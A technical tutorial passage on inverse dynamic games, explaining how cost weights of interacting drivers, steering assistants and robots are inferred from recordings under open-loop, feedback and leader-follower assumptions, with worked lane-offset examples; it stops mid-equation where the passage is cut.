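# Inverse dynamic games: learning agents' cost functions from their interactions in driving and robotics

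## The inverse problem: what is recorded and what is unknown

An inverse dynamic game is the problem of inferring what each of several agents was trying to achieve from a record of their interaction. The agents might be cars at a junction or two people steering one machine. The usual approach assumes that each agent tried to keep its own cost low (lost time, discomfort, closeness to others) while taking the others' behaviour into account. The analyst then looks for costs under which the recorded behaviour makes sense for all the agents at once. Engineers use these costs to simulate traffic, predict nearby drivers, and plan the motion of automated vehicles and robots among people.

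Suppose a driver in the slow lane of a motorway is doing 110 km/h when a car on the slip road draws level and starts to move across. The driver slows to 95 km/h and stays there until a gap opens. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) mention this kind of case in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, noting that some drivers slow down because they believe another driver wants to merge. An analyst who fits a cost to the speed trace and leaves out the other car will wrongly conclude that the driver prefers to drive at 95 km/h, and will mispredict the driver's speed the next time the lane is empty.

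The obvious fix is to model the merging car in the driver's problem as a moving obstacle on a fixed path. This is much better and sometimes enough, but it goes wrong if the driver expected a different path from the one the analyst supplies, or if the driver was influencing the other car as well as reacting to it. Suppose the driver sped up so that the merging car would drop in behind. If the model fixes the other car's path, the acceleration has no purpose, because the other car falls back whatever the driver does. The fit can then explain the acceleration only as a preference for high speed or small gaps.

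### The parts of a dynamic game

In a dynamic game, $N$ agents choose control inputs over $T$ time steps, the horizon. The state $x_t$ holds whatever about the scene matters for what happens next. For cars this usually means each car's position, heading and speed. At step $t$ agent $i$ chooses an input $u_{i,t}$, for instance an acceleration and a steering command, and the dynamics turn the present state and everyone's inputs into the next state:

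$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_{1,t},\dots,u_{N,t}).$$

In traffic, each driver controls only their own car, so the agents are mechanically independent and linked only through their costs. When a driver and an assistance system share a steering column, both act on the same state.

Each agent has a cost, which it adds up over the horizon. Nearly everyone who works on the inverse problem writes it as a weighted sum of features,

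$$J_i=\sum_t \theta_i^{\top}\phi_i(x_t,u_{1,t},\dots,u_{N,t}),$$

where the features $\phi_i$ are known functions, such as squared speed error or proximity to another car, and the cost weights $\theta_i$ are the unknowns. For merging cars on a highway, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, used nine features covering progress, comfort and safety. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fit ten numbers per vehicle. Eight of the ten are weights. One of these sits on a conflict term that grows when two crossing cars, each carrying on at its present velocity, would come close within the next 1.5 seconds. The other two numbers are the driver's desired speed and the delay with which the driver perceives other cars. Neither is a weight, since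 both act inside the features, so the weighted sum is a convention that people drop when they need to.

Now hold every other agent's behaviour fixed. Agent $i$ faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and the solution is its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies $u_1^*,\dots,u_N^*$ in which every agent is playing a best response to the rest:

$$J_i(u_i^*,u_{-i}^*)\le J_i(u_i,u_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every alternative }u_i\text{ and every agent }i,$$

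with $u_{-i}$ standing for the strategies of everyone except $i$. No agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. All of them might still do better by changing together, so an equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anybody. It also matters what a strategy is (a fixed sequence of inputs, or a rule that reacts to the state) and whether one agent commits first. The analyst has to choose.

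Peters (2026) argues in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* that assuming the agents jointly minimise one total cost forces a common objective on them, which leaves no room for nudging or blocking. Assuming an equilibrium lets each agent keep its own interests, but it is still a strong assumption about people, and modellers differ in how literally they take it. Khakpour and colleagues treat it as a computational device for resolving conflicts between vehicles and do not claim that drivers solve games.

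### From costs to trajectories, and back

The forward problem is to find an equilibrium and its trajectories, given the cost parameters $\theta$, the dynamics and the initial state. There may be more than one equilibrium. At a junction with no signals, for example, the same costs can produce one equilibrium in which the first car goes ahead and another in which it waits. Which one a solver finds can depend on its initial guess.

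The inverse problem is to find cost weights under which the behaviour in one or more demonstrations (recorded interactions) is an equilibrium, or close to one. The analyst normally takes the dynamics, the list of features, the horizon and the number of agents as known. Errors in these assumptions can distort the estimated weights. For example, if drivers at a junction were also responding to a cyclist who is missing from the feature list, the weights on the listed features will partly reflect the cyclist's effect.

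Ideally, the recording contains every state and every input. Traffic recordings fall well short of that, since a camera above a junction records positions but not pedal use. Khakpour and colleagues use data from video of four intersections in Washington, D.C., at ten frames a second. The recordings lack the phases of the traffic lights, so the modellers had to add the permissions to go themselves, based on the footage. Li and colleagues built a simulated highway example with worse gaps. It has two cars over 40 time steps, with noisy positions, no speeds, and no observations from step 11 to step 19. In that example, the initial state must also be estimated.

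No recording contains the agents' costs, so researchers can compare inferred weights with the true ones only in simulation. Even a perfect recording may fit many sets of weights, including useless ones. If every weight is zero, for example, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

### The KKT conditions in words

Testing the Nash inequality directly requires comparing each agent's plan with every other plan it could have followed. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace this with a local test. If a plan is locally optimal, no small change that the constraints permit can lower its cost to first order.

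The dynamics are the main constraint, since a car can only reach a position if its inputs take it there. Each constraint has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the agent's cost would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. At every step, the KKT conditions require the direct cost of a little more input to balance the value of the resulting change in state, as measured by the multipliers. A second set of equations links the multipliers from one step to the next. For a limit such as maximum braking, the multiplier is zero unless the plan reaches the limit.

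*Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) combines these equations for all agents with the dynamics, and uses the resulting system in place of an equilibrium in which each agent fixes its input sequence at the start. A plan can pass this first-order test without being the agent's best, just as the slope of a hill is zero at the summit as well as in the valley. This cannot happen when the costs are convex in the agent's own plan and the dynamics are linear, but driving models rarely have both properties.

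Most fitting methods use the KKT conditions. Some look for the weights that make the recording violate these conditions least. Others solve the game for trial weights and compare the solution with the recording.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

A driver (agent 1) and a steering assistant (agent 2) both correct a car's lane offset $x$, its distance from the centre of the lane. They have two steps:

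$$x_1=x_0+u_{1,0}+u_{2,0},\qquad x_2=x_1+u_{1,1}+u_{2,1}.$$

Agent $i$ minimises

$$J_i=q_i\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)+u_{i,0}^2+u_{i,1}^2.$$

The dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, so this is a linear-quadratic game, the class that theorists understand best. Each agent's cost has two features, the squared offset and the agent's own squared effort. We can fix the weight on effort at 1 because multiplying an agent's entire cost by a positive number doesn't change its choices. Then $q_i$ is the weight agent $i$ puts on being off centre relative to the effort of steering back. For given behaviour by the other agent, agent $i$ corrects strongly when $q_i$ is large and hardly steers when it is near zero.

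The unknowns are $q_1$ and $q_2$. Both equal 1, but the analyst does not know this. The best possible recording contains the three offsets and all four inputs. A recording of the offsets alone shows the total correction at each step, but not how much each agent contributed.

The driver and the assistant both aim to keep the car centred here, but their interests still conflict. Each one's cost function penalizes the whole offset but only its own effort, so each benefits when the other does the steering.

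A one-step version of the game shows what can happen when an analyst fits the driver alone. The car starts at an offset of 3, and agent $i$ minimises $q_i x_1^2+u_i^2$, where $x_1$ is the offset after both agents steer. Setting the derivative with respect to $u_i$ to zero gives $q_i x_1=-u_i$, so each agent's correction equals its weight times the remaining offset. With both weights at 1, each agent steers by $-1$ and the car ends at an offset of 1.

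If the analyst leaves out the assistant, the driver seems to have faced an offset of 3, corrected 1 and accepted the remaining 2. The condition then gives $q_1=1/2$, so the driver appears to care half as much about the lane centre as they really do. If the analyst instead includes the assistant's recorded $-1$ as fixed, the remaining offset is 1, and the analyst gets the correct value, $q_1=1$, without solving a game.

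The same is true in larger games. Peters and colleagues show that with exact recordings of states and inputs, and costs linear in the weights, the KKT conditions split into a separate set of linear equations for each agent. If an agent took the others' inputs as given, the analyst can estimate its cost function separately, using the inputs the others actually chose. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) similarly argues that single-agent methods in driving research work well in practice because they can supply something like a best response to the other agent's action.

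The same error can occur if the driver anticipates the assistant. Suppose the car starts at an offset of 5 and the driver steers first, knowing that the assistant will then remove half of the remaining offset. The driver's best choice is $-1$. The assistant adds $-2$, and the car ends at 2. An analyst who treats that $-2$ as fixed applies $q_1x_1=-u_1$ and again finds $q_1=1/2$, even though this time the recording is perfect and includes both agents. The driver steered less because the assistant would correct part of the offset, but the analyst mistakes this for weaker concern about the lane centre.

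Mehr and colleagues measured such errors in a simulation where they knew the true costs. They generated 200 demonstrations of two or three agents travelling to their goals while avoiding each other. They fitted the costs once for all agents jointly and once for each agent separately, treating the others as obstacles. They then ran new scenes under each set of costs and compared the resulting feature distributions with those under the true costs, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For the collision-avoidance feature in one two-agent task, the divergence was 0.044 for the joint fit and 1.766 for the separate fits.

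That gap probably overstates the advantage of joint fitting. The demonstrations came from the same kind of noisy equilibrium that the joint method assumes, and the researchers cut the trajectories into shorter pieces for the separate fits only, to save computation. In one of the three-agent tasks, the separate fits did better on control effort for all three agents.

On real traffic, the difference in prediction accuracy can be modest. Khakpour and colleagues compared their game with a variant in which each vehicle plans against fixed predictions of the others, and the game was more accurate by 0.33 m in cross-validation. On a separate held-out set, the game's mean error was 7.42 m. Position error is a coarse test of the learned costs, though, because quite different costs can produce similar paths when the situation resembles the recorded one.

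### Where the problem came from

Inverse optimal control, the single-agent version of the problem, goes back to a 1964 paper in which Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear control law is optimal for some quadratic cost. He also showed that the inverse problem is ill-posed. Inga Charaja's *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior* (2020) describes how control theorists then gradually shifted from recovering costs to designing controllers, until Nori and Frezza in 2004 looked for a cost that would explain measured trajectories. By then, Russell and Ng had posed a similar problem in computer science as inverse reinforcement learning, mostly for agents with finitely many states and actions.

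Before 2017 there were only scattered extensions to games, such as Fujii and Khargonekar's 1988 treatment of a linear-quadratic case. Several groups then published in 2017. Rothfuß and colleagues chose the weights that came closest to satisfying the first-order conditions of a Nash equilibrium. Köpf and colleagues assumed that the strategies of all agents but one were known, which reduces the problem to a single agent. Molloy and colleagues worked on games with fixed input sequences, and one of their methods solved the forward game again for each new guess at the costs, 388 times in one simple example. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) introduced a probabilistic model of the recorded behaviour for any number of agents. The application in Inga Charaja's thesis is close to the lane-offset game above. In a cooperative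 steering experiment, 52 people worked in pairs with their steering wheels coupled.

From 2020 the work moved towards robots and road traffic. Awasthi and Lamperski added limits on states and inputs. Le Cleac'h and colleagues estimated other agents' costs during the interaction, and Mehr and colleagues fitted 87 recorded merges from a highway ramp in China. Peters and colleagues dealt with noisy and incomplete recordings for agents that fix their inputs in advance, and Li and colleagues did so for agents that react to the state as it changes. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses the surrounding scene to learn costs, on the grounds that an earlier network for learning the weights ignored rich map information.

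The theory has gaps even for linear-quadratic games. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025), which estimates the strength of random disturbances along with the costs, describes the multi-agent problem with noise as largely unexplored. There is also a gap for games with constraints that make one agent's permitted choices depend on what another does, such as a rule against collisions. The solution to such a game is a generalized Nash equilibrium, and according to *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), nobody has yet exactly described all the costs consistent with one.

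## Choosing how the agents are assumed to play: open-loop, feedback or leader and follower

The analyst has to decide what each agent could see and what it expected of the others before fitting the weights, because the same recording can give different weights under different assumptions.

### Open-loop play

In an open-loop game each agent observes only the initial state $x_0$ and then fixes its whole input sequence $u_i=(u_{i,0},\dots,u_{i,T-1})$. A set of these sequences is an open-loop Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the Nash inequality when each agent's only alternatives are other fixed sequences. In equilibrium the agents predict each other's inputs correctly, but when agent $i$ considers deviating, it assumes the others would keep the same inputs.

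Take the two-step lane-offset game with both weights equal to 1 and a starting offset of 11. An agent's second input affects only $x_2$, while its first input affects both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Setting the two derivatives of $J_i$ to zero gives

$$q_i\,x_2=-u_{i,1},\qquad q_i\,(x_1+x_2)=-u_{i,0}.$$

With $q_1=q_2=1$, the second step becomes $x_2=x_1-2x_2$, so $x_1=3x_2$. The first step becomes $x_1=x_0-2(x_1+x_2)$, so $x_0=11x_2$. Starting from $x_0=11$, the offsets are therefore 3 and 1, and each agent steers $-4$ and then $-1$. An analyst with this recording can solve the same equations for each agent's weight, which is $4/(3+1)=1$ from the first step and $1/1=1$ from the second.

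In open-loop play, each agent takes the others' inputs as fixed, so an agent that controls only its own body assumes it can't influence where the others go. Li and colleagues give an example with two agents moving in two dimensions. The first wants the second to end up at the origin, and the second wants to catch the first. In the open-loop version, the first agent never moves, because moving would take effort and it doesn't expect to change the second agent's path. If the second agent reacts to what it sees, the first can lead it to the origin. Each version of the game has a single equilibrium, and the resulting trajectories differ substantially.

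Drivers often act to get a reaction from other drivers. For example, a driver may accept some discomfort now by edging towards the lane marking so that the car behind will open a gap later. In an open-loop model of separate cars, a driver can brake or speed up for a gap, but can never act in order to get another driver to react.

### Feedback play

In a feedback game each agent observes the state at every step and chooses a rule $\gamma_{i,t}$ that maps the current state to an input, $u_{i,t}=\gamma_{i,t}(x_t)$. Write $g_i$ for agent $i$'s cost at one step and $V_{i,t}(x)$ for its cost-to-go, the total cost it will pay from state $x$ at step $t$ onwards. The rules form a feedback Nash equilibrium if, for every agent, every step and every state,

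$$V_{i,t}(x)=\min_{u_i}\Big[g_i\big(x,u_i,\gamma_{-i,t}^*(x)\big)+V_{i,t+1}\big(f(x,u_i,\gamma_{-i,t}^*(x))\big)\Big],$$

and $\gamma_{i,t}^*(x)$ is the input that achieves the minimum. The words "every state" matter. The rules must remain an equilibrium even from states that the agents would never reach if they all followed the rules, a property known as strong time consistency. Open-loop equilibria need not have it.

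To solve the lane-offset game this way, start from the end. At the last step each agent steers $-x_2$, which leaves $x_2=x_1/3$, so each agent's rule is to steer $-x_1/3$. Counting the penalty on $x_1$ itself, each agent's cost from there on is

$$x_1^2+\left(\tfrac{x_1}{3}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{x_1}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{11}{9}\,x_1^2.$$

At the first step each agent therefore minimises $\tfrac{11}{9}x_1^2+u_{i,0}^2$, which gives $u_{i,0}=-\tfrac{11}{9}x_1$. Substituting this into the dynamics gives $x_0=\tfrac{31}{9}x_1$. If the starting offset is 31, the next two offsets are 9 and 3, and each agent steers $-11$ and then $-3$.

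Suppose the analyst records this and assumes open-loop play. The second step gives the correct weight, $q_i=3/3=1$, but the first gives $q_i=11/(9+3)=11/12$. Both agents seem to have cared slightly less about the lane centre at the first step than at the second, although their costs never changed.

The reason is that each agent expects the other to help. Suppose the driver leaves an extra unit of offset after the first step. An open-loop driver assumes that the assistant's second input will stay the same, and so expects to face the whole extra unit. A feedback driver knows that the assistant will remove a third of it, so early effort is worth a little less. The feedback driver balances that effort against $x_1+\tfrac23x_2=\tfrac{11}{9}x_1$, while the open-loop driver balances it against $x_1+x_2=\tfrac{12}{9}x_1$. The ratio of these two quantities is the false weight of 11/12. Both agents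 hold back in this way, so starting from an offset of 31, each incurs a cost of 220 in feedback play, compared with about 214 in open-loop play.

The 8% error is small because the horizon is short and the agents want the same thing, and noise in a real recording could easily hide it. The direction of the error depends on the game. Feedback agents do less early on in this game because their efforts replace one another, but in the game where one agent leads the other to the origin, the feedback agent does more, and an open-loop fit cannot explain its movement.

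### Re-solving an open-loop plan

Robots rarely carry out a whole open-loop plan. Most planners use a receding horizon, in which they solve the game, execute the first input, observe the new state and solve again. The robot therefore reacts to what happens, even though no single plan accounts for reactions. This is the usual, and reasonable, defence of open-loop models in robotics. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, built an open-loop solver for this kind of use and tested it on miniature race cars.

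In the lane-offset game, replanning fully recovers the feedback reaction to a gust of wind. The car starts at an offset of 11, and both agents plan to steer $-4$ and then $-1$. After the first step, a gust pushes the car from an offset of 3 to 6. If the agents stick to their plan, the car ends at 4. If they solve the game again from 6, each steers $-2$ and the car ends at 2. The feedback rule of steering $-x_1/3$ gives the same result.

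Replanning does not change the first input. From an offset of 11, agents who replan still steer $-4$, whereas feedback agents would steer about $-3.9$, because only feedback agents account for how the other will react. The difference is trivial here, but the two kinds of agent behave completely differently in the game where one agent wants to lead the other to the origin. The first agent stands still in every new open-loop plan, so replanning more often doesn't help.

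Replanning also leads to wrong weight estimates if the analyst ignores it. Suppose both agents make a new two-step plan at every step, as a receding-horizon planner does. From 11, each steers $-4$ and the car reaches 3. Their new plan from 3 starts with $-12/11$, which moves the car to $9/11$. An analyst who treats the two recorded steps as one two-step plan gets a weight of $22/21$ from the first step and $4/3$ from the second. The agents steered harder at the second step than they had first planned because they were now planning for a third step, which the analyst's model leaves out. The analyst can avoid this error by treating every recorded input as the start of its own plan, but must then know or guess how far ahead the agents look.

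### What each choice costs to compute

For open-loop play, the analyst can solve the KKT conditions of all agents over all time steps as one system. In the lane-offset game, this system is four linear equations for four inputs. Realistic driving games have nonlinear equations and collision constraints, but each step's variables interact directly only with those of neighbouring steps, and Newton-type solvers exploit this structure. According to Zhang and Tsiotras, an earlier open-loop solver, ALGAMES, was faster than a leading feedback method on autonomous-driving benchmarks, and another, RD3G, controlled two race cars while solving the game 29 times a second.

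These solvers stop when the first-order conditions hold, so they can return a plan that isn't a minimum, such as driving straight at the middle of an obstacle when a swerve to either side would have a lower cost. Zhang and Tsiotras add a check for this. For each agent, they build a matrix from the curvature of its problem and the constraints in force, then count the positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. If the agent has $d$ decision variables and $t$ independent constraints in force, a local minimum requires $d$ positive eigenvalues, $t$ negative ones and none equal to zero. The solver can get these counts from a factorisation of the matrix without computing the eigenvalues. A point that passes is a local equilibrium, so one of the agents might still do better with a quite different manoeuvre.

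Feedback play takes more computation because the conditions are nested. Agent 1's condition at the first step depends on how agent 2's input at the second step would change with the state. Agent 2's rule for that response comes from its own condition, which depends on every agent's rule at the third step, and so on to the end of the horizon. In linear-quadratic games, a backward matrix recursion solves these conditions, as in the hand solution. For nonlinear games, the common approach is to approximate the game by a linear-quadratic one around the current trajectory, solve that, move the trajectory towards the solution and repeat. The standard version of this method, iLQGames, has no constraints, so collision avoidance has to be expressed as a penalty.

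The computation needed to solve the game matters more in the inverse problem than in the forward one, because some fitting methods solve the game again for each trial set of weights.

### Leader and follower

In a Stackelberg game one agent, the leader, commits to an action first. The follower observes it and responds. With $L$ for the leader and $F$ for the follower,

$$u_F^*(u_L)\in\arg\min_{u_F}J_F(u_L,u_F),\qquad u_L^*\in\arg\min_{u_L}J_L\big(u_L,u_F^*(u_L)\big).$$

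The follower takes the leader's action as given, as it would in a Nash equilibrium. The leader chooses its action knowing how the follower will respond to each option.

If the follower has several equally good responses, the definition needs a rule for ties. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the "strong" version, in which the follower picks the response best for the leader. In *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024) have the leader prepare for the response worst for the leader, though they also assume that the follower has only one best response to the leader's optimal choice.

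The earlier one-step example with a start of 5, in which the driver anticipated the assistant, is a Stackelberg game with the driver as leader. The assistant's best response is $u_2=-q_2x_1$, so the final offset is $x_1=(5+u_1)/(1+q_2)$. The driver knows this, and the condition for the driver's best choice is

$$\frac{q_1\,x_1}{1+q_2}=-u_1.$$

With both weights at 1, this gives the same inputs as before, $-1$ and $-2$. The driver's cost is 5 and the assistant's is 8. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have steered $-5/3$ and had a cost of about 5.6, so going first lowers the driver's cost by about 0.6 and raises the assistant's by about 2.4.

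The earlier value of $q_1=1/2$ was wrong because it assumed simultaneous play, which drops the factor $1/(1+q_2)$. The assistant's weight is still correct, because the follower's condition is the same in both kinds of game. But the analyst needs the follower's weight to recover the leader's, so the problem no longer splits into a separate set of equations for each agent, as it does for exact recordings of open-loop Nash play.

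The analyst could also assume that the assistant led. This gives a third pair of weights:

| Assumed order | Driver's weight | Assistant's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leads (true) | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose at once | 1/2 | 1 |
| Assistant leads | 1/2 | 3/2 |

All three pairs reproduce the recorded inputs exactly. Recordings from other starting offsets wouldn't help tell the pairs apart, since every input in this game scales with the offset, but an unexpected input from the driver would. If the driver unexpectedly steered $-3$, an assistant that follows would respond with $-1$, while one that had already chosen its input would still steer $-2$.

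In a game with several steps, the leader can commit to its whole sequence at the start (open-loop Stackelberg) or to one step at a time (feedback Stackelberg). The difference can be large. If the driver leads in the two-step game from an offset of 6 and commits to both inputs at the start, its best choice is to steer $-1$ and then not steer at all. The assistant, knowing that the driver won't help at the second step, steers $-3$ and then $-1$. The offset is 2 after the first step and 1 after the second.

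The driver's commitment works only if the assistant believes it. Once the car is at 2 and the assistant's early effort is in the past, the driver would do better to steer $-0.4$ than to do nothing. Because the leader may later want to abandon an open-loop Stackelberg plan, the model suits a leader that is bound by its announcement. An analyst who mistakes the recording for simultaneous open-loop play would infer a weight of $1/3$ from the driver's first step and 0 from the second, and would wrongly conclude that the driver had stopped caring where the car went. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) studies when the open-loop and feedback Stackelberg solutions remain optimal for a leader that revises its beliefs about the follower's response during the game.

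### When one agent really does lead

The leader-follower model fits best when the situation itself determines who decides first. For example, a driving assistant commits to a recommended path by displaying it before the driver responds. In *Stackelberg Meta-Learning for Strategic Guidance in Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning* (2022), a robot with good sensors leads because it has better information, guiding a robot with limited sensing and computing power around obstacles. The open-loop Stackelberg solution is used as the plan for both robots.

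In traffic, it is less clear who leads. A human driver who edges out first may be leading, or may only have failed to see the other car. In the hardware-in-the-loop work, a binary input specifies whether the controller's own car leads. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) puts three drivers in a fixed order, so that the second follows the first and leads the third. However, as acknowledged in the paper, the followers' best responses are not guaranteed, because drivers do not share their utilities with each other.

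The theory also assumes that the follower observes the leader's strategy, but a pedestrian facing an automated car sees only the car's actions. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) models a follower who estimates the leader's strategy from earlier encounters, for instance from how often the car stopped. The leader's expected return can then be lower than if the follower knew the strategy. Software that behaves the same way at every crossing is a plausible leader only after people have encountered it often enough to learn how it behaves.

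### Inferring who leads

Khan and Fridovich-Keil estimate the leader's identity during the interaction. In their example, one car overtakes another on a two-way road. The car in front seems to be the leader at first, but position alone isn't enough to tell. The driver behind might be pressuring it to go faster by tailgating, or the driver in front might be slowing down, confident that the driver behind won't risk a crash.

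Their method is a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses and reweights them as observations arrive. Each guess specifies a state of the two cars and which one leads. Between observations, the leader in each guess has a small fixed probability of switching. For each guess, the filter solves a feedback Stackelberg game under that leader, predicts where the cars should be and compares this with the noisy measurement. Guesses whose predictions fit badly drop out, and the share of the remaining weight on each leader is the estimated probability that it leads. In the overtaking example, the probability shifts from the front car to the overtaking car during the manoeuvre.

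Khan and Fridovich-Keil tested the filter on simulated driving, where its inferences about who was leading matched expectations about right of way. This is a sensible first test, but it is limited because nobody has a record of who is actually leading in traffic, and a much simpler rule might produce the same agreement. The filter also requires heavy computation because it has to solve a game for each guess. In one test game, in which a shepherd herds a sheep, their solver needed about 1,100 iterations on average to converge.

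The larger restriction is that the filter assumes both agents' costs are known. It needs this assumption because, as the three rows of the table show, a change of leader and a change of cost weights can explain the same behaviour when the costs are free to vary. Khan and Fridovich-Keil mention that other methods can infer costs from noisy observations, but they leave open whether estimating leadership and costs together is computationally feasible. It is also unclear whether the data could determine both.

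*TSC* (2026) identifies leaders without solving games. It trains driving agents by reinforcement learning, and each agent predicts the probability that it will have to yield to each nearby vehicle. The agent treats a vehicle as a leader if this probability exceeds one half by some margin. It can have several leaders at once, which suits a busy junction better than a single leader-follower pair. Because the agent can't see its leaders' upcoming actions, it responds to predictions of them, which only approximates a Stackelberg response. A leader here is little more than a vehicle with priority. It may not have chosen its action with the follower's response in mind, which is the part of the Stackelberg assumption that changes the inferred weights.

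### Learning the follower's costs by acting

A leader that doesn't know the follower's costs can choose actions that will draw informative responses, which an analyst with a fixed recording can't do. Suppose the driver in the one-step game isn't sure whether the assistant's weight is 1 or 3. From an offset of 5, the driver's usual input of $-1$ draws a response of $-2$ if the weight is 1 and $-3$ if it is 3. If the driver instead steers 3 units the wrong way, the responses are $-4$ and $-6$. The difference between them is twice as large, so the two weights are easier to tell apart when the data are noisy. But if the weight is 1, the driver's cost for this step is 25 instead of 5.

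Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, apply the idea to whole trajectories. The leader assigns a probability to each of a finite number of hypotheses about the follower's cost. The follower tries to track some linear function of the leader's trajectory with little effort, and its inputs vary randomly around the best ones. Each hypothesis therefore implies an average path for the follower and a spread around it. After observing the follower, the leader updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

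For each pair of hypotheses, the leader computes the distance between their predicted average paths, scaled by the spread. It then chooses the inputs that make the smallest of these distances as large as possible, so that no two hypotheses remain hard to tell apart. The optimisation is not convex, but it can be written as a difference of two convex functions, and a standard procedure for such problems usually finds good local solutions. While it is learning, the leader ignores its other objectives and only keeps its inputs smooth.

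Ward and colleagues simulated two tasks with small wheeled robots, each starting with three equally likely hypotheses. In the first task, the follower chases one of three rovers that the leader controls, and the leader has to work out which one. The optimised inputs send the three rovers in different directions. In the second, the leader is a driving assistant that suggests a path round an L-shaped road, and the follower is a driver who goes at the suggested speed, slower or faster. The researchers compared the optimised inputs with random ones over 100 simulations of each task. In the pursuit task, the error in the probabilities was orders of magnitude smaller with the optimised inputs. In the driving task, the advantage became significant only after about six seconds. The researchers attribute this partly to the road boundaries, which leave the leader less room to separate the hypotheses.

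Six seconds is a long time in traffic, and the setting is also easier than real traffic because the leader shares its planned trajectory with the follower at each step and the follower's true type is always among the candidates. Ward and colleagues note that the method does not handle nonlinear dynamics or collision avoidance, and that it ignores the possibility of a deceptive follower. Deception matters whenever the follower can gain from being misread. For example, a driver who would give way might act stubbornly for a few seconds to persuade the automated car to yield.

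*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of hypotheses with a continuous range of weights. A leader and a follower play the same game many times. The follower chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda J_F)$, where $J_F$ is its cost, so lower-cost actions are more likely. A larger $\lambda$ brings the follower closer to an exact best response. The leader estimates the unknown parameters by maximum likelihood, then picks the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the follower's possible responses depend on the parameters. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimates converge to the true values as the number of rounds grows.

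Their second algorithm takes account of what the learning costs. In round $t$ the leader minimises

$$\text{expected cost of the action}-\rho_t\times\text{information from the action},$$

where $\rho_t$ shrinks towards zero. At first the leader accepts some loss to learn about the follower, and later it acts on what it has learned. For quadratic costs Chen and colleagues prove that its actions approach the Stackelberg equilibrium. The guarantees are for the long run, and they rely on strong conditions: the leader knows $\lambda$, knows the form of the follower's cost, and can count on any two candidate parameter values producing different responses whatever it does. A car that meets another car once has no long run. An assistant that drives with the same person every day does, so the method seems a better fit there. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) builds the same trade-off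 into a single continuous interaction, in which the leader follows a reference path and accepts some deviation from it to get a sharper estimate of one hidden parameter of the follower.

The leader can also choose its action without knowing the follower's cost. In *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (Li and Han, 2023), the leader tries small variations of its action, observes the follower's approximate best responses, and uses them to estimate which way to move. The leader ends up near its optimum, at a distance that depends on how inexact the responses are. This method needs a follower who will respond to many nearly identical actions. It also produces nothing that carries over to new situations, and the main reason for inferring costs is that they do carry over.

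### A rule for choosing, and signs of a wrong choice

Open-loop play is a sensible starting assumption, with a new plan at every step if the agents were replanning. It takes the least computation, and for short encounters in which drivers mostly respond to gaps, its error may be smaller than the noise. Feedback play is a better choice when an agent acts to influence another's reaction, for example by blocking, nudging or leaving work for another agent to do. An open-loop model can miss this behaviour entirely, and on simulated data from feedback players, Li and colleagues found that a feedback fit also predicted new situations better. A leader-follower model needs evidence of commitment from outside the trajectories, such as a displayed plan or a fixed control program, because models with any order of play may fit the trajectories equally well, as the table shows.

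If the analyst fits the early and late parts of an interaction separately and the estimated weight changes, for example from 11/12 to 1 or from 1/3 to 0, the agents may have been playing a different kind of game from the one in the model. The weight can also change for other reasons, such as a missing feature or a horizon that is too short, so the change alone doesn't identify the problem. Another sign of a wrong choice is that an agent seems to care about very little under the fitted cost function, even though it clearly moves with purpose.

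A flexible cost can hide these signs. If the analyst of the feedback recording allows separate weights on the two offsets, the open-loop equations fit perfectly, with a weight of 8/9 on $x_1$ and 1 on $x_2$, but the fitted model attributes the drift to a preference that neither agent has. A better test than the quality of the fit is to hold out recordings in which someone did something unexpected, such as braking late or abandoning a lane change, and check whether the fitted model predicts how the others responded.

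## Fitting costs by minimising violations of the equilibrium conditions

Once the analyst has chosen a kind of play, they can fit the weights without solving the game. They insert the recording into every agent's KKT conditions, treat the weights as unknowns, and pick the weights that minimise the remaining violation, called the KKT residual. Rothfuß and colleagues brought this approach from single-agent inverse optimal control to open-loop games in 2017.

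### The conditions for one agent

In an open-loop game, agent $i$ minimises its cost subject to the dynamics. Write $u_t$ for the inputs of all agents at step $t$. The agent's Lagrangian is its cost plus the dynamics equations, each multiplied by a vector of multipliers $\lambda_{i,t+1}$:

$$L_i=\sum_t\theta_i^\top\phi_i(x_t,u_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda_{i,t+1}^\top\big(f(x_t,u_t)-x_{t+1}\big).$$

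All agents share the dynamics, but each has its own multipliers, because the same shift in the state can lower one agent's cost and raise another's.

At a local optimum, the derivative of $L_i$ is zero with respect to every state and every one of the agent's own inputs:

$$\Big(\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\theta_i+\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{i,t+1}-\lambda_{i,t}=0,$$

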